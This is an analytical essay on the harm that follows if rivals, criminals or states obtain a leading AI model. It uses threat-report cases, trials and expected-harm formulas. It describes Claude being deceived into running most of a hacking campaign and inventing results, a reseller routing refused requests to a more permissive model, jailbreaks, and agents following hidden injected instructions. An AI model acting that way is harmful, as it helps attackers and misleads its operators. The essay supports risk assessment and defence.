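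Developers also need chips to discover methods, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it depends more on methods that others publish or fail to protect. When good methods stay secret, the rival is likely to take longer to catch up.

### When two companies make the same discovery

Several results from late 2026 suggest that the leading American developers are only weeks apart in some areas. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), dates its model's discovery of the main algorithm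 to 16 October. If Anthropic found a refutation first, its lead was at most ten days.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The result means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. On 5 December, the companies announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026).

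This is good evidence that if either company had not existed, the other would probably have made the same discoveries soon afterwards. OpenAI would therefore gain little mathematical ability by stealing Anthropic's model.

The release dates make the two companies look somewhat closer than they are. A company with a finished proof has a reason to publish as soon as a competitor does, so two proofs released on the same day may have been found weeks apart. Both companies also try famous problems, where matching results attract attention, so a fair count would include the discoveries that only one of them made.

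The evidence doesn't apply to a rival with a weaker model and less computing power. Suppose a leading model solves a hard problem once in every 10,000 attempts, and its developer can run 1,000 attempts a day. The developer can expect a solution in ten days. A rival with an equally good model but a seventh of the chips would need 70 days. If the rival's model also succeeded only once in a million attempts, the expected time would be 7,000 days, or about 19 years. In practice, the rival would improve its model long before then, but it couldn't match the discovery within weeks.

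A rival can skip this search when the leader publishes the answer. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods for attacking encryption, so a state that wants those methods must find them itself, steal them, or steal a model that can find them again.

For the encryption weaknesses, the date of access may matter as much as the length of the lag. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. If a hostile state needed until September 2027 to find the weaknesses with its own models, the companies should have replaced the vulnerable encryption by then. If the state instead stole a capable model in December 2026 and found the weaknesses in January, it could have several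 months to use them before the companies finished. If it stole the same model a year later, with the same nine-month lag, it would have no such opportunity against those companies.

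## Whether the new holder would do serious harm

How much harm a rival does with its head start depends on what it wants, what it can already do and whether the model supplies something it lacks.

### What different rivals want

Hostile states already have the staff, money and tools to spy on other governments, watch their own citizens and build weapons. A better model would mostly let them do more of this work, or do it faster.

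Most criminal groups want money. A gang that lives on extortion has no use for a pathogen that could kill its own members, so we should expect it to commit more theft and fraud. Some criminals want the best models badly enough to attack AI companies for them. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking attacker who had broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies and then targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

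A few groups and individuals want to kill large numbers of people, but most of them lack the skill to do it.

North Korea has the motives of both a state and a criminal gang. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency had become a major source of funding for the country's weapons programmes. If a model helped North Korea steal more, the harm would include both the victims' losses and whatever the money paid for.

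### Known weapons and new ones

A state that already makes a chemical or biological weapon doesn't need a model to explain how. A model may help it more in developing a new weapon, because its specialists have laboratories and experience but don't yet have a design that works. A small group may be able to find published research on a known weapon but lack the skill to use it, and a model that acts as a patient expert tutor could help with that. Even with a good model, the group probably couldn't develop a new weapon.

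Some invented figures show the pattern. Each is the chance that the holder would succeed if it tried.

| Holder and weapon | Without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State programme, known weapon | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| State programme, new weapon | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Small group, known weapon | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Small group, new weapon | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

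The model adds most to the state's work on new weapons. But a state may hold back from using a weapon because it fears retaliation or infecting its own people, while a small group that wants mass deaths may use whatever it makes. The four points the model adds for the group could therefore lead to more expected harm than the ten it adds for the state.

Anthropic divided the threat similarly in its February 2026 risk report. For known weapons, it worried about individuals or small groups with limited resources, and for new ones, about moderately resourced teams, such as those with expert backing. It rated the first risk "very low but not negligible" and the second low, with substantial uncertainty.

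These ratings don't apply equally to a stolen copy. The first relied partly on filters and other safeguards that a thief would leave behind. The second relied on Anthropic's judgement that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not capable enough to help with new weapons, which would also be true of a stolen copy. But in September, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models' ability to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

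A model could also help a state by reducing the number of people it needs to work on known weapons. Anthropic's threat report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. One of its most senior officials, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. If a model did part of the work, fewer people would know enough to expose such a programme.

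### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

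People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. The operators got it to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims.

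Outside experts doubted parts of this account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted security researchers who complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check the story or look for the attackers on their own networks. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Both sides had a commercial interest, since Meta published open-weight models and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's September 2026 report included technical traces for many of its newer cases.

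Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found it hard to accept that Claude did 90% of the work. She told Live Science that existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Most of the experts in the article, *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, thought the exact share mattered little, because even 50% would make spying easier.

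The estimate of added harm depends heavily on how much of the work people still have to do. If staff time is what limits the group and people do only 10% of the work, the group can run ten times as many operations as it could by hand. If people do half the work, it can run only twice as many. Claude adds less if existing scripts could already do some of the work. Suppose scripts could do 70% and Claude raised this to 85%. The share left for people would fall from 30% to 15%, so the group could run almost seven times as many operations as it could by hand, but only twice as many as it could with scripts alone.

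The group could also have used another model. A security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers had to use Anthropic's model if China was doing so well in AI. Perhaps Claude was enough better than Chinese models to be worth the risk of detection. Anthropic did notice the campaign and banned the accounts. With a stolen copy of Claude, the group could have continued until its victims noticed.

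### How much AI added in the 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast an attacker works, how many victims they can handle and how much expertise they can apply to each. The table gives four of the hacking cases. The last column is a judgement, since nobody ran the same operations without AI for comparison.

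| Attacker | What Anthropic reported | What would probably have happened without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, with AI agents that rebuilt its malware when security products detected it | The same kind of spying, but slower and with more staff |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work | Similar thefts from fewer victims |
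| Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month | Some break-ins, but probably far fewer new vulnerabilities |
| One French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly political, and built a search engine for exposing a movement's supporters | Perhaps a few break-ins, and a much cruder search tool |

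The Russian group gained mainly speed, and the ShinyHunters affiliates gained scale. Both types of attacker were doing serious damage before they had AI, so the model increased a harm that already existed. The activist gained depth, which is the report's best evidence that AI can turn a minor attacker into a serious one. Anthropic thought that campaigns like the activist's would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but it depends on the investigators' view of what one person can do unaided.

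The comparison is clearer for fraud because we can estimate how much labour the model replaced. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, they sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to real people. If a paid worker could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers to match that. It could have hired them, but their wages might have made the fraud unprofitable.

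These comparisons are with having no AI at all, so they overstate what the attackers would lose without Claude in particular. Some attackers used free attack software that works with various models. In one biology case, a service that resold access to Claude used a competitor's model for the requests Claude would refuse. The service was back within days after Anthropic banned its accounts.

Other features of the report make a stolen model look less dangerous than it might be. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, with safeguards in place, and none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic could also report only the misuse it noticed. But it chose its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to what a typical criminal would achieve.

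### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the company's account of the five months before the theft.

In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, held several rounds of interviews and gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems, and nine days later they carried out the theft.

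The AI tool belonged to Binance, the victim, so the attackers didn't need to steal a model from its developer. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that every other step of the attack used classic methods and that "none of it required a model". Without the tool, the attackers would still have controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached his colleagues another way, so it is unclear how much the tool helped.

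Segal's point is about what the attack required, so the attackers may still have used AI to write malware or prepare for the interviews, as security experts have warned such groups may do. But if conventional methods were enough to steal $6.3 billion, an assessor should not attribute the whole loss to a model just because AI played some part. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

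A better model could still make thefts like this more frequent. Much of the five months probably went into studying employees and winning their trust, and a model can do that for many targets at once. If it let the same staff attempt three such thefts a year instead of two, the added harm would be the expected loss from the third attempt.

### What a trial with novices found

Controlled trials can answer the question these cases leave open. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus.

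The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 320 people in each group. A very large effect, such as a rise to 30%, would almost certainly have shown up. The result is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help.

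The trial's result is weaker evidence about current models, which are more than a year newer and much better at scientific work. Performance on the physical part of the job may improve more slowly than test scores, because a novice still has to handle the equipment. That is a reason to expect some of the result to hold, but only a new trial could confirm it. To represent theft, that trial would have to use a current model that does not refuse requests.

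A trial with novices also can't show what experts would gain. Anthropic gives some evidence about experts from real use. One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu, but the company's filters blocked this work on all but its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another case, someone used the newer Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft included the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

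Writing a grant application is very different from making a weapon, and Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that experts in such institutions find current models useful enough to get around restrictions on using them, but not how much sooner the models could help anyone make a weapon.

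### Weapons, armies and police

Anthropic has more direct evidence on conventional weapons. It described six cases, in which the users mostly already had hardware and expertise and needed software. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In another case, freelance developers in Russia worked on a drone swarm designed to choose human targets and attack them without a person's approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded parts of the code onto circuit boards.

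Without Claude, these groups could have hired programmers or used another model, so they would probably still have made progress, but more slowly. The Yemeni group had built offline simulation tools, which it kept when Anthropic banned its accounts.

China's army has more alternatives. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the November report from two US House committees cited procurement records in which the military sought servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The army has used such models in exercises for "intelligent attack" and for writing medical records. Much of this is office work that any large organisation might automate.

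The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch of China's army responsible for cyber operations. The committees reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The visits make military access to Zhipu's models and staff more plausible, although the army could download the company's open-weight models without them. What the visitors discussed is not public, and the visits could have been for anything from buying software to testing its security.

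A stolen American model would therefore help China's army only to the extent that it is better than the best Chinese model. There is some evidence that this difference matters to military researchers. Anthropic found someone linked to Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, using Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user evidently found Claude worth using despite also having a model running on an internal network.

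A military would gain much more from stealing a model's weights than from stealing a password to a hosted model, because only the weights would run on an isolated network. The House committees found that the army had explored using Chinese models on such networks.

Police and intelligence services may gain more from a model than other state bodies do, because watching people takes a lot of labour. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. At the operator's request, the part of the system that writes a file on any phone number no longer required a warrant. In China, according to Anthropic, a religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts now has a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month.

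Mali could have hired more programmers or bought a system from a commercial vendor, so Claude may have mostly saved it time and money rather than made the surveillance possible. But the harm will continue even though Mali has lost access to Claude, because the system runs on the intelligence service's own machines with a local model. Anthropic's ban stopped only further work on the design. A government also has little reason to hold back from surveilling its own citizens, whereas it might hold back from using a biological weapon. An assessor can be fairly confident that a repressive state would use a stolen model for surveillance.

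Propaganda is different because writing it is seldom the hard part. A French advertising company used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little response. The operations that reached the largest real audiences belonged to state media, which already had radio stations and television channels. A better model would help them produce more, but they would have their audience without it.

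### A rival that means no harm

A competing company that wants only a better product can still do harm by offering customers a stolen or copied model with weaker filters. Suppose the original developer's filters let through 10 of a thousand dangerous requests, while the rival's let through 500. If the rival's previous model would have answered those 500 almost as well, the added harm is only the difference in the quality of the answers.

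Tests suggest that gaps in safeguards can be this large. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That test is more than a year old, so an assessor should repeat it on the rival's current model. The reseller that avoided Claude's refusals is more recent evidence. Its developers tested the service before each release with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the service failed if it sent any of them to Claude instead of a more permissive model.

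If the company publishes the weights, its filters matter less, and the harm depends on who downloads the model. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cited public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No evidence suggests that DeepSeek wanted this. The attacker might have managed with another open-weight model, so the breaches are better evidence of what published models make possible in general than of how much DeepSeek's model added.

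Accidents can happen even if the company keeps the model to itself. CAISI also tested whether AI agents follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in material they read, such as an email. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow these instructions instead of the user's. If a company or ministry gave such an agent access to its files, an attacker could steal them even if no one inside acted maliciously.

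A stolen model would keep its original training, so it might resist such tricks better than the rival's own models, at least until the rival retrained it. If the rival would otherwise have used a weaker, less reliable model for the same job, the theft could even make an accident less likely. The danger grows if the rival trusts the better model with more important work, such as running a power network, without monitoring it more closely.

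## Estimating later misuse and the total harm

Whoever copies a model's weights can keep them for decades, so an estimate of total harm has to include misuse in later years and by later holders. The file stays the same, but the tools, chips and people available to use it will change.

### How a stolen copy becomes more dangerous

Better tools can make an old model more useful without changing its weights. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a stolen model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the attack in 36% of attempts. If someone later writes software that detects a failed step and has the model retry it once, the success rate for each step rises to 99.75%, and the model completes the attack in 95% of attempts. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real failures can be hard to detect and a retry often fails the same way.

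The holder can also keep training the model, for instance to restore biological knowledge that the developer removed from the training data. A thief who fails at this today can try again in two years, when someone may have published a better method or dataset.

Running the model gets cheaper too. In the earlier example, one running copy needed 24 chips and cost $1,728 a day. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same copy would cost $432 a day after four years, and more groups could afford it.

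Each holder may also sell the file, lose it to a hacker or give it away. If every holder has a 20% chance each year of passing a copy to one new party, the expected number of holders grows from one to about 2.5 after five years and 6 after ten. The number is unlikely to fall, because nobody can recall the copies. A state that stole the model for research might lose it to a group that wants to use it for an attack.

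### What makes it less dangerous

Once a rival can download an equally good model, the stolen one no longer gives it any extra ability. This limits most of the effects above, because better tools and cheaper chips also help people who use open-weight models. Five years after the theft, a stolen model may be more dangerous than it was at first and still add almost no counterfactual harm. A new holder adds harm mainly if it gets the model while nothing it could download is as good.

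A model that is good at finding software flaws has fewer to exploit as developers repair them. If it could find 100 serious flaws in widely used programs, and developers repaired half of the remaining ones every three months, about six would be left after a year. Repairs protect only the organisations that install them, so a hospital with old computers stays exposed for longer.

Defences against biological weapons take longer to build. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said that robust defences against them are hard to build, and that it was hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh AI-assisted risks, as they might in hacking. After scientists used AI to produce new viruses, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons mature.

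One such layer is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*, an online reference article, reports that screening now catches 97% of threats after a recent fix. If a buyer could place ten orders, each with an independent 3% chance of getting through, there would be a 26% chance that at least one succeeded. Screening therefore works much better if someone investigates the orders it rejects.

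### Harm that ends and harm that lasts

Some kinds of harm stop growing once the rival would have caught up anyway. If a stolen model lets a gang run twice as many frauds for eight months, and the gang could then have downloaded an equally good model, the theft causes eight months of extra fraud. The victims may never recover their money, but the theft causes no further losses after that.

The harm can outlast the head start if the rival uses that time to do something it could not have done later. A state that builds a weapon eight months early has it for eight extra months. But if a new defence would have stopped the state from building the weapon later, the theft adds risk for as long as the weapon exists. Similarly, a spy who copies a ministry's files just before the ministry repairs its systems keeps them after the repair.

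A research lead may last even longer, because a better model helps its holder build the next one. Suppose a stolen model lets a rival do 12 months of AI research in eight months, which puts it four months ahead of where it would have been. The table shows how that gain could change over the next two years.

| What happens after the head start | Gain after two years |
|---|---|
| The gain halves every year, as the rival would have learned the same things from others | 1 month |
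| Research continues at the same speed with or without the theft | 4 months |
| Each advance speeds up the next, so the gain grows by 5% a month | 13 months |

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes the last case. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, the report warned that an authoritarian regime with a "self-reinforcing lead" in AI could gain sudden advantages in war and surveillance. Anthropic considered an extreme version most relevant to its decisions, in which automated research would have the same effect as scaling up AI development by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year.

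There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisation METR (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

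METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, which makes this better evidence than a company's own claim. But outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

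A twofold speedup at Anthropic also doesn't mean a thief would get one, since Anthropic has its own staff, methods and chips. A constant doubling would give the thief a fixed gain, as in the second row of the table. The gain compounds only if each new model speeds up research more than the last.

### A formula for harm during the head start

For harm that ends when the rival would have caught up, an assessor can multiply four numbers:

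**Expected harm = probability of access × years of extra capability × rise in the yearly chance of a major event × damage from that event**

The earlier definition of counterfactual harm leaves out the first number because it assumes the rival already has access. A company needs that number to decide how much to spend on security.

Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of stealing a model and would otherwise need eight months to get an equally good one. During those months, the stolen model would raise the yearly chance of a major attack from 0.5% to 2%, and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is 0.10 × 8/12 × 0.015 × $100 billion, which is $100 million, or $1 billion if the theft has already happened.

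The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Expected harm | High value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of access | 2% | $20 million | 50% | $500 million |
| Head start | 4 months | $50 million | 24 months | $300 million |
| Yearly chance with the model | 0.6% | $7 million | 5% | $300 million |
| Damage | $10 billion | $10 million | $10 trillion | $10 billion |

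The estimate depends most on the damage, because an attack on one country's banks and a pandemic can differ a thousandfold in cost. Two people who disagree about the result may have different events in mind. The expected harm would be about $67,000 if every input took its low value and $450 billion if every input took its high value. That range is too wide to show whether the risk is large, but the formula helps people find which input they disagree about.

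As in the earlier hacking example, the expected harm is about half as large if the rival's own models improve steadily over the eight months.

The formula doesn't work for lasting harm, because it covers only the period before the rival would have caught up. An assessor can add a separate term, equal to the probability of access times the chance that access causes a lasting change times the damage from that change. Suppose the chance of access is again 10%, a stolen model has a 5% chance of giving the rival a lasting lead it would not otherwise have had, and the lead would do $1 trillion of damage. This term is then $5 billion, or 50 times the result for the head start.

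Nobody has good data for the 5%, and money is a poor measure of harms such as a country's loss of political freedom. But leaving the term out effectively sets it to zero, and an assessor should give a reason for that too.

### Published figures for the inputs

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates two of the inputs. In its scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

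This $100 billion is an expected cost per year, whereas the worked example used the damage from one event. Dividing it by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives about $12 trillion, or 1.4 million deaths, for each epidemic. With the same 10% chance of access and eight-month head start, the formula gives $6.7 billion instead of $100 million.

That figure would be too high for most thefts. In the scenario, a large population of graduates gains the ability, which could happen if someone published a stolen model. If the thief kept the model private, far fewer people would gain the ability, and the chance of an attack would rise by much less.

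Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated a similar rise. According to Longterm Wiki, they expected AI to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and thought safeguards could bring it nearly back to 0.3%. A stolen copy would lack the developer's safeguards, but those outside the model, such as DNA screening, would still work. Both estimates depend on expert judgement because there have been so few attacks.

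Broader surveys are harder to use. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) described a study whose respondents gave a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic in the next five years, such as causing a million deaths. But according to the headline, one in five scientists think that AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which is a different claim. If the 20% is a probability and the risk is constant, it equals about 4.4% a year. That figure covers AI catastrophes of any kind, so it is far too broad to use as an estimate of how much one stolen model raises the risk.

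These surveys concern harm from AI in general, so an assessor must estimate the probability of theft separately, mainly from the developer's security and the rival's skill. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. A forecast of theft could take the same form, for instance the probability that a leading developer will confirm the theft of its weights by the end of 2028.

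### Anthropic's estimate for new weapons

Anthropic's August 2026 report estimated the risk from new biological and chemical weapons by multiplying the chances of three steps. A well-resourced party would have to try to develop a weapon far worse than Covid-19, succeed, and then use the weapon or let it escape. The February report had described the same steps without numbers and called the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

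The table uses the ranges that thezvi took from the August report. The last two rows multiply them.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given party makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of use or escape per decade, after success | 5% | 20% |
| Total for one party, per decade | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Total for ten parties, per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

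The totals thezvi reports are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. Both are ten times the result for one party, so they imply about ten parties. The number of parties matters as much as any of the percentages, since twenty parties would nearly double the risk.

The report also noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. This implies at least $20 trillion per event. Anthropic thought a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, or $200 trillion. The expected cost would then be about $1 billion a year at the low end of the estimate and $400 billion a year at the high end.

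These totals include risk that would exist without the stolen model. To find how much the model adds, an assessor has to multiply the steps twice, once with the model and once without, and subtract. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of making an attempt either way, a stolen model raises its chance of success from 5% to 10%, and the chance of use is 20%. The model then raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% per decade, or by about 0.01 percentage points a year. Over an eight-month head start, with $200 trillion at stake, the theft adds about $13 billion of expected harm.

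### Testing thezvi's objections

thezvi distrusts arguments that reach a small number by multiplying several unlikely steps, and pointed out that this one has only three. The total is small mainly because Anthropic gave each step a low probability, so the objections to those probabilities matter most.

The 1% to 10% estimate for an attempt seemed too low to thezvi, at least for large countries that expected to succeed. In February, Anthropic had cited "credible evidence" that secret weapons programmes exist. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks described cases in the company's September report as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic made, since Anthropic did not accuse the scientists in those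 cases of intending harm. A secret programme may also work only on known weapons, which would not count as an attempt here.

If one country is certainly trying and the other nine parties keep their original chances, the high estimate nearly doubles, from 2% to about 3.8% per decade. The low estimate rises about elevenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,800. If three countries are certainly trying, the high estimate is about 7%.

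thezvi called the 5% to 20% chance of use or escape "crazy low", especially for accidents, which have happened before. A 20% chance per decade is about 2.2% a year. If the true chance were 50% per decade, or 6.7% a year, the high estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20. However, a party that finishes its weapon in the eighth year has only two years left in which to use or lose it. Multiplying by the chance for a full decade therefore overstates the risk within that decade, which partly offsets this objection.

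thezvi also thought it a mistake to trust the range so much when the method itself is uncertain, and would not put the risk as low as 0.2% a year even without AI. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% per decade, but allows a 10% chance that the method is wrong and the risk is 5%. The overall estimate is then 0.59%, nearly six times as high. A small doubt about the method can matter more than the exact figure for any step.

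The published estimates for smaller epidemics give some support to Anthropic's high figure of 0.2%. They put the yearly chance without AI at 0.15% for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker and 0.3% in the expert survey. Anthropic's figure is about the same, but it is for an event at least ten times as bad as Covid-19, which should be rarer. The figure therefore doesn't look obviously too low, though thezvi's objections make the estimate of 1 in 20,000 hard to defend.

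### Common errors in these estimates

An assessor who multiplies the chances of several steps may wrongly treat them as independent. Suppose a new weapon is equally likely to be hard or easy to develop. If it is hard, all three steps have Anthropic's low probabilities, and if it is easy, they all have the high ones. The steps' average probabilities are 5.5%, 5.5% and 12.5%, which multiply to about 0.04% for one party. But the correct method is to multiply the probabilities within each case and then average the two results, which gives 0.1%. This is more than two and a half times as high because the high values occur together.

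Steps can also depend on each other in ways that lower the risk. For example, a group patient enough to finish a weapon may be too cautious to use it. Reviewers can check whether an assessment accounts for such dependence by looking at how it words each step. It should give the chance of success for a party that has chosen to try, and such a party probably already has some reason to expect success.

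A lack of known attacks does not show that there is no risk. If the yearly chance of an attack were 20%, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in three years. A period without known attacks therefore rules out only fairly high rates, and an attack that nobody detected or traced to AI would not appear in the record.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had those conversations, according to thezvi. In February, while the filters were off, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible. In August, it raised the rating to low.

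Tests can mislead an assessor in a similar way. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that some safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they assume that making a weapon requires hands-on skills that can't be put into words. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case is weak evidence about how hard it is to grow a virus, but it is a good reason not to assume that a lack of laboratory experience will stop every attacker.

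This error often appears in statements such as "we have seen no evidence of misuse" that don't mention how likely the assessor would have been to see it. A useful assessment includes what monitoring was in place and how much misuse it would probably have caught. The developer's monitoring would catch no misuse of a stolen model that runs on the thief's own machines.

Finally, an assessor may count only the harm from the first holder. Suppose a state steals a model, gains an eight-month head start and becomes more likely to cause a $100 billion disaster, by 0.2 percentage points a year. The expected harm from the state over those eight months is about $133 million. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a criminal group gets a copy from the state four months later, 20 months before it could otherwise download an equally good model. If the model raises the group's yearly chance of causing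 a disaster of the same size by 1.5 percentage points, the expected harm from the group over those 20 months is $750 million.

An assessment with this error usually names one rival and uses one lag throughout. Each likely holder should have its own lag, starting on the date that holder gets the file. In this example, the possibility that criminals get a copy accounts for about 85% of the estimated harm, even though they probably never will.

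## Whether staying ahead prevents a rival's misuse or hastens it

Several companies that consider powerful AI dangerous build it anyway, because they think someone less careful would take the lead if they stopped. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building the technology could simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If this is right, a careful leader reduces the harm its rivals can do. But a leader also helps its rivals catch up, which could make that harm happen sooner.

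### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four premises:

1. A rival would reach the same capability even if the careful company stopped.
2. The rival would do more harm with it.
3. The careful company can keep its lead.
4. It would use the lead to reduce harm.

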